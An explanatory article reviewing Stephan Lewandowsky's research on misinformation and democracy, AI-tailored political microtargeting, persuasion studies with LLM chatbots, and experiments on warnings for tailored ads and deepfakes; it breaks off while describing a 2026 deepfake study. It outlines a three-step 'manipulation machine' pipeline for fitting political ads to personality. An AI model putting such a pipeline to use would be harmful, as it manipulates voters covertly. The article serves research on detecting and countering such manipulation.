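# Stephan Lewandowsky on generative AI, misinformation and elections

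## Who is Stephan Lewandowsky, and how does he think misinformation harms democracy?

Stephan Lewandowsky (born in Berlin in 1958) is a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol who studies misinformation and its effects on democracy. He began as a memory researcher, finishing a doctorate on recognition memory at the University of Toronto in 1985, and for years afterwards he wrote computer simulations of how people remember and decide. He says in an older University of Bristol profile that he then grew interested in how people update their memories when something they believe turns out to be false, and from there in how myths persist in a whole society. In 2005 he and three co-authors found that American participants kept believing claims about the Iraq War after learning that the claims had been officially retracted. He went on to study science denial, mostly about climate change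 and vaccines.

He moved from the University of Western Australia to the University of Bristol in 2013, and online platforms have since become a main subject of his research. His current Bristol page places his work at the "pressure points" between online technology and human cognition. It lists platform algorithms among his interests but does not mention generative AI. The British Academy, which elected him a fellow in 2026, counts more than 300 scholarly publications and around 100 opinion pieces. It also says that *Technology and Democracy*, a 2020 report for the EU on which he was first author, helped shape European digital legislation.

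Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows this. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to mislead. Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system for text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A deepfake is AI-generated video or audio in which a person appears to say or do something they did not.

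### Why false beliefs stick

Lewandowsky's account of misinformation predates ChatGPT, and its psychological half appears in two long reviews. The first, *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012), starts from ordinary conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is being truthful, relevant and clear unless something suggests otherwise. Listeners suspend belief only if they pay close attention, find the message very implausible or distrust the speaker, and people who are busy or uninterested rarely make the effort. This default usually serves them well. In a late-2025 interview with Economic.bg, *The battle with AI generated content is about to be lost*, Lewandowsky gives the example of a neighbour who tells you which day the rubbish is collected and has no reason to lie. Some psychologists go further and claim that nobody can understand a statement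 without accepting it for at least a moment. The 2012 review mentions this only as a suggestion, and its argument doesn't depend on it.

When people do stop to check a claim, they tend to ask whether it fits what they already believe, whether the story is coherent, whether the source is credible and whether other people believe it. Each of these checks can go wrong. In one experiment that Lewandowsky and colleagues describe, the more often participants read the same statement from the same person, the more widely they thought others shared the view. In the second review, *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (2022), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues add that repetition makes both true and false claims more believable, that the effect can last for months, and that knowing the right answer beforehand does not reliably prevent it.

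Correcting misinformation only partly undoes its effect. The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep relying on information in their judgments after learning that it is false. The standard experiment uses a made-up news story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that someone had carelessly stored gas cylinders and oil paints in a closet. Some then read that the closet was in fact empty. Later everyone answers indirect questions, such as what caused the black smoke, and the researchers count how often the answers draw on the gas and the paint. According to the 2012 review, a retraction at most halves the number of such answers, even among people who remember the retraction, and in some studies it made no difference.

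One explanation is that the retraction leaves the reader without a cause for the fire. A reader who gives up the gas and paint has nothing to put in their place, so they come back to mind whenever a question calls for a cause. This fits with the fact that the remedy that works best in the laboratory is to supply another cause. If the correction adds that investigators found arson materials, the effect can disappear. Other explanations start from the way memory stores the false claim alongside its correction. Ecker and colleagues describe two accounts of why the claim can still prevail: the reader may never have properly connected the correction with it, or a cue may later bring up the claim without the correction. They treat these accounts as complementary, and think both can explain why a detailed refutation works better than a bare denial.

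Lewandowsky and his colleagues have changed their view of how often corrections backfire. The 2012 review warned that corrections can strengthen the false belief. It cited a study of patient handouts on flu vaccination that set myths beside facts. Half an hour after reading one, people mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen a handout. Ten years later, Ecker and colleagues judged that corrections do not generally plant false beliefs in people new to the claim, and that even corrections that contradict a person's worldview typically do some good. They now make the more modest claim that corrections help but often leave some of the misinformation's influence in place, and that the benefit can fade within weeks.

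### Why democracy needs shared facts

Lewandowsky argues that citizens in a democracy need certain knowledge in common. In *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy*, he, Ecker and colleagues name two kinds: trust in elections, and reliable knowledge with which to debate policy.

The first kind keeps the losing side committed to elections. Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky point out in *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* (2023) that the public has to know that the electoral system is fair and that a party that loses today may win next time. If enough people stop believing this, the losing side has little reason to accept the result. They give the attempts to nullify the 2020 US election as their example.

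The second kind concerns the quality of decisions. The argument borrows from the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that a large and varied group that pools its knowledge will tend to decide better than a single ruler. A crowd fed falsehoods loses that advantage. This argument is more contestable than the first. As Nieman Lab notes in its account of the paper, theorists still dispute whether democracies do decide better, though few doubt that a wise crowd needs accurate information. A reader who values democracy only for its fairness could reject the second argument and keep the first.

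Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky accept that a democracy can tolerate some rumor and outright lying, but argue that beyond some point deliberate falsehood erodes the public's shared reality. They do not say where that point lies, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present, when researchers still disagree about much simpler questions. Allen and Rand (2024), in *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, describe a vigorous debate over how large the problem of online misinformation is.

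### Whom he blames

The difference between misinformation and disinformation hardly matters in the two reviews. Ecker and colleagues decline to draw a sharp line between them because psychologists do not yet know how much intent changes a claim's effect on the person who hears it. The distinction is much more important in Lewandowsky's writing for the public, where his concern is who is responsible.

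In November 2023, Lewandowsky and John Cook, who researches climate misinformation at the University of Melbourne, published a short article, *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here’s how we can fight back* (Lewandowsky and Cook, 2023). They cite polls in which nearly 70 percent of Republicans questioned the legitimacy of the 2020 presidential election, and call this a direct result of disinformation from Donald Trump. They also blame the fossil fuel industry for funding organizations that denied climate change, and conservative and free-market think tanks for denying any science that might lead to regulation. Some of the same operatives, they write, moved on from climate to Covid and used the same methods, above all personal attacks on scientists and officials. Trump's claim that the election was stolen is on record, but it is much harder to establish that the industry's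 campaign delayed climate policy by "several decades", as they put it, because nobody can observe what the policy would have been without the campaign.

Two months later Lewandowsky, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and the philosopher Andy Norman made a similar case in Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*. After listing popular false beliefs, including some about Iraqi weapons and Covid vaccines, they write: "Somebody lied to these people." The liar is usually a politician or a broadcaster. Their main evidence comes from the pandemic. Before it, registered Republicans and Democrats died at equal rates. Once vaccines were widely available, excess death rates were up to 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap almost vanished in the counties with the highest vaccination rates. That pattern is good evidence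 that vaccination made the difference. To connect the deaths to disinformation, they rely on two more studies. One linked false statements on Fox News to lower vaccination among its viewers, and the other found that strong Trump supporters were less likely to get the vaccine. Both findings are associations, and people who already distrusted vaccines may also have preferred Fox News.

The three authors also criticize, more briefly, Meta, Google, Twitter and Amazon for cutting the staff who dealt with hate speech and misinformation just before a year of elections. They discuss these cuts alongside a campaign by the Republican congressman Jim Jordan against misinformation researchers. The authors say the researchers collected 22 million tweets for analysis and flagged about 3,000 of them as possible breaches of Twitter's rules, contrary to one theory behind the campaign, which held that they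 had helped the government censor all 22 million. In the late-2025 interview, Lewandowsky went further and said the root of the problem was the platforms' business model, which depends on holding people's attention.

Lewandowsky is not a neutral witness on attacks against researchers, because he has been involved in such a dispute himself. In 2014 the journal *Frontiers in Psychology* retracted a paper in which he and his co-authors had analyzed conspiratorial responses by climate skeptics to his earlier work. The retraction notice reported no academic or ethical fault and cited an unclear legal context. The journal's editors later said the main reason was that the paper did not sufficiently protect the people it studied. Lewandowsky said this contradicted the agreed notice.

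Neither of the two articles on who is damaging democracy mentions AI. Lack of interest can hardly explain the omission, since ChatGPT had been public for a year when the first came out, and an op-ed under his name on AI-tailored political ads followed in February 2024. He returned to the wider theme that October in an essay for *Science*, "Truth and democracy in an era of misinformation". CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists him as the essay's only author. It also lists a 2024 study of generative AI and political persuasion that he wrote with Almog Simchon and Matthew Edwards.

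### From evidence to intuition

Lewandowsky's most recent work on this subject examines why voters forgive politicians who lie. In the book chapter *Willful Construction of Ignorance*, he contrasts two kinds of political falsehood. Officials who claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were disputing the facts of a single reality, which inspectors could check. He argues that many of Trump's false claims instead reject the idea that there is any truth apart from people's opinions. *When liars are considered honest*, by Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025), develops this contrast into a theory of honesty. Some people judge speakers honest if their statements are accurate, and others if they sincerely mean what they say. By the second standard, a politician can repeatedly make false statements and still be considered honest.

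He and his colleagues have looked for this shift in what politicians say. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023) studied tweets by members of the US Congress from 2011 to 2022 and separated "belief speaking", which appeals to sincerity, from "fact speaking", which appeals to evidence. Among Republicans, a 10 percent rise in belief speaking went with a 12.8-point fall in the quality of the sources they shared, as scored by the rating company NewsGuard, but there was no such link among Democrats. In *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches*, Aroyehun and colleagues (2024) scored speeches since 1879 by how far the language of evidence outweighed the language of intuition. The score peaked in the mid-1970s and has fallen since. Lower scores went with more polarization, more income inequality and a less productive Congress.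 Changes in the score came before changes in inequality, which suggests that the shift in language may have contributed to inequality, though something else could have driven both.

Lewandowsky presented this material in Utrecht in January 2026, in a keynote at the final meeting of SOLARIS, a three-year EU-funded project on deepfakes and generative AI. According to Economic.bg's *Disinformation and misinformation undermine facts and democracy*, he told the audience that misinformation undermines common knowledge. He said that fact-checkers had counted more than 30,000 false or misleading statements in Trump's first term, and that the bigger problem was that Trump's voters thought him sincere anyway. He then described the move from evidence to intuition since the 1970s and tied it to inequality, and through inequality to poorer health and slower growth. In the article this reads as a chain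 of causes, which is more than the study of speeches can support. The article mentions AI only in its closing description of SOLARIS.

That is limited evidence, because the news report is short and the journalist may well have kept Trump and dropped a remark about chatbots. The organizers' account, from SOLARIS, describes the lecture in a single sentence, as being about misinformation and public understanding in complex digital environments. Still, a meeting about generative AI was an obvious place to focus on AI, and the reported argument was about politicians, much as in the two articles.

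Lewandowsky most likely sees AI as a new tool for people he already blamed. In the 2022 review, published ten months before ChatGPT, Ecker and colleagues warned that the internet lets senders fit persuasive messages to the psychological profiles of individual users, and added that technology alone could not explain how common misinformation had become. If AI wrote such messages cheaply, they would still reach people who tend to trust what they hear and whose memories are hard to correct. But he rests his argument about democracy on the stolen-election claim, climate denial and the Covid falsehoods, none of which depended on generative AI. That argument could therefore hold even if his warnings about AI proved exaggerated, and the warnings need evidence of their own.

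## Why does he say generative AI makes political manipulation cheaper and more personal?

Lewandowsky wrote about AI and political advertising in *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, a Scientific American op-ed of 21 February 2024 written with the psychologist Almog Simchon and the computer scientist Matthew Edwards. They say that generative AI can write and customize messages "at an industrial scale and within seconds," and that it can fit them to a reader's personality, which makes them more persuasive. They also say that it has "dramatically lowered the cost" of targeting voters, which used to take a lot of money and expertise.

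A campaign could use generative AI to produce a million tailored ads for almost no money and still gain little, if voters respond to them much as they would to any other ads. There is fairly good evidence that generative AI makes it cheap to produce ads in large numbers. The claim that tailoring makes them more persuasive is more disputed, and it is the one that Lewandowsky and his colleagues tested themselves.

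### What AI does to volume and cost

At its peak during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Producing content with an LLM takes far fewer people. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* describes a test in which researchers used publicly available models to produce 102 blog articles of tailored health disinformation in a short time. *Generative propaganda* describes a real case, in which the operators of a state-backed website accidentally published some of their AI prompts in September 2023, which gives an approximate date for their switch to an LLM. The site published more articles after the switch, but its output had slowed in the two months before, so a simple before-and-after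 comparison would overstate the increase.

This evidence doesn't show whether anyone read the extra articles or believed them. Campaigns also have to pay to reach an audience, not just to produce text. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with an LLM chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That is a saving of roughly a quarter to a half, but the ordinary methods were still much easier to scale up. The estimate is for chatbots and may not apply to tailored ads, where writing accounts for a different share of the cost.

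Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) make a similar concession in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the research paper behind the op-ed. They expect the benefits to go to whoever is best placed to deliver targeted content to very large populations. In the op-ed they stress instead that "bad-faith political operators" can now use the technique. Both can be true, but cheap writing helps an operator who already has an audience much more than one who doesn't.

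### How the "manipulation machine" works

Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people according to personal traits, often inferred from their online behavior. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company folded in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. Simchon and colleagues think its claims were most likely exaggerated and accept that its impact is hard to establish.

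They take the idea behind it more seriously. They cite research in which a computer model using 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged that person's personality more accurately than a spouse did. They also cite a review in which messages matched to their audience had a modest advantage (a correlation of 0.17), but acknowledge that some experiments found no benefit from targeting political ads. David Rand, who worked on one of the more favorable studies, told MIT News that targeting will often be a good idea but is "clearly not mind control."

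What Simchon and colleagues call a "manipulation machine" would automate the work in three steps:

1. Software infers a person's personality from what they like or read online.
2. An LLM rewrites a political ad to suit that personality.
3. A second model checks the result by predicting how strongly the new text will appeal to people with the trait in question.

The last step replaces the slow testing of each version on human readers. The authors chose openness to experience as their test case. This trait, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, describes how much a person seeks out new ideas and experiences. They gave the LLM a short definition of openness and an existing ad, and asked it to rephrase the ad for people high or low on the trait. They note that the request broke none of OpenAI's usage rules at the time, so no safeguard blocked it.

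One of the ads came from a campaign for access to Covid vaccines. The original said vaccines should be available to "everyone, everywhere" and asked readers to press Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, to act. The version for open people began "Experience the extraordinary" and invited them to join a "global movement." The version for less open people began "Protect yourself and your family" and recommended "the traditional approach."

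The versions differ in message as well as style. The message of the original and the high-openness version is that everyone should have access to vaccines, while that of the low-openness version is mainly that readers should get vaccinated. Someone may therefore prefer one version for its message rather than its style.

The experiments also relied on a personality questionnaire rather than inferring participants' personalities from their likes. Other studies suggest that such inference is possible, but any errors in it would weaken the match between reader and ad, and these results do not account for that.

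### What the four studies found

In each study, British participants rated how persuasive they found ten ads laid out like Facebook posts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first two studies used real ads that ran on Facebook between 2019 and 2021. The other two used ads rewritten by GPT-3 and by the early-2023 version of ChatGPT, and each participant randomly saw either the high-openness or the low-openness version of an ad.

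To measure how badly an ad fitted a reader, the authors put the openness of both on a common scale, on which 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their matching score is the distance between the two:

matching score = |z(person) − z(ad)|

A score of 0 is a perfect match, and higher scores mean a worse match. The effects below are the change in rating per unit of mismatch.

| Study | Ads | Participants | Effect per unit of mismatch | 95% confidence interval |
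|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Real Facebook ads | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| 1b | Real Facebook ads | 804 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| 2a | Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| 2b | Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

If a reader is one standard deviation more open than average (z = 1) and an ad is one standard deviation below average in openness (z = −1), the matching score is |1 − (−1)| = 2. This mismatch lowers the expected rating on the five-point scale by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 points if ChatGPT wrote the ad, and by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 points for the real ads in study 1b. The model also includes separate terms for the reader's openness and the ad's, because open people might rate every ad more highly and some ads may be better than others. Both calculations hold those terms fixed.

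The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057), so the authors' claim of "consistent efficacy across four studies" is generous. GPT-3 may have been bad at the task. According to the scoring model, its high- and low-openness ads differed by only 0.07 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. The authors then chose for their experiments the ten pairs from each model that differed most. This is a reasonable way to test the technology, since a campaign could select its ads the same way, but it means the results describe the best ads rather than typical ones.

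The largest effects came from ads that nobody had rewritten with AI. The sets of ads differ, so the comparison is rough, but nothing here suggests that an LLM matched ads to readers better than ordinary campaign copy already did by chance. The LLM offered a quick way to make more of these ads.

Simchon and colleagues call their effects "rather small" but argue that small effects can become substantial at scale. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted a person as persuaded if the rating passed the midpoint of 3. Moving from the median mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, and moving from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more. They add that elections are often decided by fractions of a percentage point. Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, agrees that a few thousand votes in a swing state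 can decide the US presidency.

In this simulation, somebody whose rating of an ad rises from 2.98 to 3.04 can count as one of the 2,490 people persuaded without changing sides or feeling any differently about the candidate or the cause. The calculation also leaves out the other side, which can buy the same tools. Bernard adds that if tailored ads become normal, the public may get used to them and the advantage may not last.

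The Scientific American op-ed told readers that people found matching ads more persuasive than mismatched ones, and that "large-scale furtive manipulation" was now within reach. It gave no effect size, so readers could not judge how much more persuasive the matching ads were.

### Is a tailored ad better than a good generic one?

Two features of the design limit what the four studies can show. First, participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed to them, but the researchers didn't measure whether their views changed. The researchers defend this choice with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. That correlation is reliable but loose, so an ad could still impress people without changing their minds.

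A more serious problem is that the abstract describes personalized ads as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones, but the experiments compared ads that matched the reader with ads that didn't. A campaign deciding whether to use personality data has a third option, which is to send everyone the best single ad it can write.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran an experiment with 8,587 Americans, using GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023. Participants first gave details such as their age, education, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some people read a message based on their own details, some read one based on false details, and some read a generic one written without any personal details. A control group read nothing.

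The generic message moved people 6.20 percentage points towards its position compared with the control group. Correctly tailored messages moved people 4.83 points and falsely tailored ones 3.12. The difference between tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant overall, and on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the generic message did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a person instead of one made no clear difference.

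If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the generic message, they would have seen only 4.83 for correctly tailored messages against 3.12 for mismatched ones. That gap wasn't significant either, but it points the same way as the result in the Bristol studies and would have looked like a hint that tailoring works. However, a bad match can put people off even if a good match is no better than no match. Participants were also slightly more likely to say that a correctly tailored message would appeal to somebody like themselves, so they noticed the fit, but it did not persuade them any further.

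Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, based on two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4's messages generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one. The researchers urge caution because their experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points and may have missed a smaller gain. Lewandowsky and his co-authors rest their case on small effects, so these results don't rebut the argument that a one-point gain would decide a close election.

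The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected to the earlier study on other grounds. They argued in a published letter that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that "simple sociodemographics" are a poor substitute for the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not prove AI tailoring useless, and said they had never claimed it did. But they found the complaint about demographics puzzling, since party, race and age shape political attitudes and are what campaigns have on file. They also noted that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies their critics relied on, among which they cited the Bristol paper.

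Hackenburg and Margetts tested the kind of targeting that a campaign could most easily do and found that it didn't help, but they did not test targeting by personality, which is what the op-ed is about. Even so, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on pop-up warnings that Lewandowsky co-wrote, calls the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established," which was too strong a claim by then.

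### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence for tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people argue online for about ten minutes with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4 percent of cases, excluding ties. Without those facts it did not clearly beat humans, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without them was just significant (P = 0.04). So demographics may be enough for tailoring after all if the model can use them in conversation. But there were only 150 debates of each kind, so the estimates are imprecise.

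Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that personalization made AI slightly more persuasive. Their study had 76,977 British participants, enough to detect a very small effect. They personalized conversations in several ways, for instance by telling the model what a participant already thought about the issue and why. On average this added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8 points, so personalization added roughly a twentieth to that effect.

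The effect exists and is small, as Lewandowsky and his colleagues had said it would be, but the result suggests that they put the emphasis in the wrong place. If a generic message is nearly as persuasive as a tailored one, a propagandist can skip the personality profile. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found something similar in advertising. Their LLM only equaled human writers when the ads were tailored to openness or neuroticism, but it beat them when the ads used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or scarcity, winning 59.1 percent of preferences. The newest models in the British study date from spring 2025, and those on sale in late 2026 are far more capable, so the 0.43 figure could be out of date.

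Personality may prove more useful for tailoring messages than demographics or prior opinions. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT messages fitted to people's psychological profiles had more influence than non-personalized ones, across seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, help explain why such results are inconsistent. In their first study, matching on openness made no clear difference to how people judged messages about flu vaccination or smartwatches. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 had changed the substance along with the style, much as ChatGPT did with the vaccine ad in the op-ed. When they told it to keep the core points the same, the matching effect appeared.

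That is encouraging for the Bristol argument, but the participants were young, highly educated Chinese adults who rated their own reactions, and the authors again compared opposite versions of a message without a neutral one. Participants as a whole also preferred the low-openness vaccine message, so a campaign that sent it to everyone might get much of the benefit without personalization.

Researchers still disagree about how much personalization adds to persuasion. Teeny and Matz reviewed the evidence in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, and Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports a common theme that individualized messages do better than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) gives more weight to the large studies that found little added value from personalization, and treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as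 separate outcomes. Only one of the LLM experiments covered by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

Studies that measure behaviour rather than stated opinions are no more decisive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and falsely tailored appeals consistently did worst. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran real ads on Meta's platforms for *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), with text aimed at men, women, young adults or over-55s. Tailoring did not raise engagement overall, and language adapted to older people lowered it among them. In a separate survey, men, women and young adults preferred the untailored ad, yet it did no better than the others when it ran, so ratings like those used in the Bristol studies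 may be a poor guide to how messages perform. However, the ads promoted a travel article, and likes and shares don't show whether people changed their political opinions.

The same researchers also ran ads without telling Meta whom to target. When the text was written to appeal to women, the share of men who saw it fell from about 63 to 54 percent, because Meta's system uses the wording of an ad to predict who will engage with it. But with some of the texts aimed at over-55s, the share of older people in the audience fell from 14 to 8 percent. An LLM may therefore do more to change who sees a message than to make it convincing, but the platform's algorithm ultimately determines the audience.

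## Can warnings and labels protect people, and what does he propose instead?

The scoring model that a campaign could use to fit ads to voters could also help protect them. A browser extension could run the model on every political ad a person sees and warn them when an ad matches their personality suspiciously well. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, who had described the "manipulation machine", hoped such warnings would weaken its effect, and they tested the idea with their Bristol colleague Fabio Carrella.

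### Pop-ups on tailored ads

Carrella and colleagues ran three studies with people who scored in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness to experience. Each participant rated 15 real political ads from Facebook in Britain, ten that matched their personality and five that did not. A pop-up appeared on five of the matching ads, chosen at random, and stayed until the participant closed it. Its final wording began "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason.

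After the first study, the researchers shortened the warning, told participants that a browser extension had produced it, and dropped ads carrying government advice, such as Covid measures, because a warning could make sound advice look like manipulation. The last study repeated the second with people who had never taken part in the team's microtargeting experiments. The table gives average ratings of perceived persuasiveness on the five-point scale.

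| Study | Participants | Mismatched ads | Matching ads, no warning | Matching ads, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning lowered ratings slightly every time, but the drop was statistically significant only in study 2b, and only narrowly (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-up made no meaningful difference. They treat any change smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.13 points, as practically zero.

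That is a loose definition of zero, because the advantage of a matching ad was only about 0.15 to 0.2 points. The pop-up removed roughly a tenth of that advantage in study 1, a fifth in 2a and more than a third in 2b. After the studies, the researchers calculated that each had at least a 94 percent chance of detecting a warning that cut ratings by 5 percent. But 5 percent of a rating of 2.7 is about 0.14 points, so a warning that strong would have removed most of the advantage. The studies are good evidence that a pop-up doesn't cancel the effect of tailoring, which is the claim in the paper's title, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing.

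Carrella and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warning did so little. Participants knew that the targeting relied on a questionnaire they had filled in themselves, which may have made it seem harmless. Some may have read the pop-up as confirmation that the ad was right for them. A warning might make people less likely to click on or share an ad, but the studies did not measure this.

Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues feature the result prominently in *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, the slides for a 2025 talk in Amsterdam. They conclude that microtargeting can be detected and that it works, but that "transparency may not be enough" to "defang" it. To show that small effects matter, they point out that the correlation between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose is only 0.11. However, that figure measures actual relief, while the Bristol studies measured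 how persuasive people thought an ad was.

On the slides, Lewandowsky qualifies the "yes" on detection by noting that a match between ad and reader may indicate microtargeting but doesn't guarantee it. The model that infers personality from what people read achieved correlations of 0.08 to 0.19, so a warning system built on it would often flag untargeted ads and miss targeted ones. The pop-up studies avoided only part of this problem, because they measured each participant's openness with a questionnaire but used the same model to score the ads.

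Lewandowsky and colleagues also list six objections to microtargeting. It exploits personal data without consent and conceals its purpose. Opponents can't debate claims they don't see, so disinformation spreads uncorrected, and politicians can make incompatible promises to different groups of voters. Foreign actors can use it to influence a country's campaigns. Most of these objections would stand even if tailored ads were no more persuasive than other ads, so they are a stronger case against the practice than the experiments are. Even a pop-up that always alerted readers to the tailoring wouldn't show the ad to the candidate's opponents.

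### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Labels should work better on deepfakes than on tailored ads. A tailored ad may be true, but a faked confession is not evidence of guilt, so viewers who know it is fake have good reason to ignore it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people ignore a deepfake when they are warned that it is fake.

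For two of their three experiments, they made a video of John Carter, a fictional local official who seems to have been secretly filmed in a bar. In the script, which they published with an earlier version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing*, he admits taking a bribe and hiding the cash in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The third experiment used a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, who apologizes to her followers after someone saw her eating a burger.

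Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. After watching the video, participants rated whether the person was guilty, on a scale whose midpoint was "impossible to say", and explained their answer. A control group for the Carter video saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

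| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Generic warning | Specific warning | Warned and thought it fake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Carter) | 175 | – | – | 53% | 54% | 12% |
| 2 (Carter) | 275 | 86% | 63% | 47% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 (Palmer) | 223 | 88% | – | 56% | 50% | – |

In the second and third experiments, the specific warning cut the share of participants who relied on the video from nearly nine in ten to about half. But around half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still used it to find the person guilty. In the first experiment, warned participants also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

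The continued influence effect would predict something like this, but the fifth and sixth columns of the table raise a doubt about that explanation. People who thought the video was fake were hardly less likely to rely on it than warned participants in general. If they had been treating it as evidence, believing it fake should have made more difference. They may instead have been answering a question about a story, in which Carter did take the money. Clark and Lewandowsky call this problem "nested fiction", since a fictional man appears in a fictional deepfake, and accept that they can't rule it out. They add that no participant's written explanation suggested confusion about it, and that filmgoers readily judge a character guilty although they know the film is fiction. That comparison seems to weaken their case, because someone who judges Carter as they would a film character may still dismiss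 a faked video of their own mayor.

Among participants in the third experiment who had read the specific warning and thought the video was fake, only 20 percent mentioned the warning when explaining why, while 80 percent pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw. Clark and Lewandowsky made that video in 2024 or earlier. As such flaws disappear, viewers will have to rely more on labels to recognize fakes.

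### What this means for laws that rely on labels

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who makes a deepfake with AI to disclose that the content is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky argue that their results undermine this reliance on transparency, and that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. Carrella and colleagues draw a similar but more cautious conclusion about the Act from the failure of their pop-ups.

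The experiments support the first half of that argument better than the second. A label that roughly halves the influence of a fake confession is useful, even though a smear campaign could still benefit from the remaining influence. The more obvious weakness of the Act's rule is that somebody who fakes a confession to ruin an opponent is unlikely to label it. Removing the video would protect people who had not yet seen it, but neither paper tested removal, and a ban would need a way to tell malicious fakes from satire.

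Any system of labels or removals also makes mistakes, and these can lead people to discount real evidence. In the second Carter experiment, when Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a genuine video, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 percent. A politician caught on a real recording could exploit this by calling it a deepfake, a tactic that researchers call the "liar's dividend". The generic warning lowered guilt ratings without making people any more likely to think the video was fake, so it seems to have spread a vague distrust. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all.

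### Later and outside evidence

Lewandowsky helped to run a larger test later in 2026, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,250 British participants for each of two experiments. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness names a local politician as the driver, while the control group saw no video. Unlike the Carter video, this setup gave participants a case to think about apart from the deepfake, although the case was still fictional.

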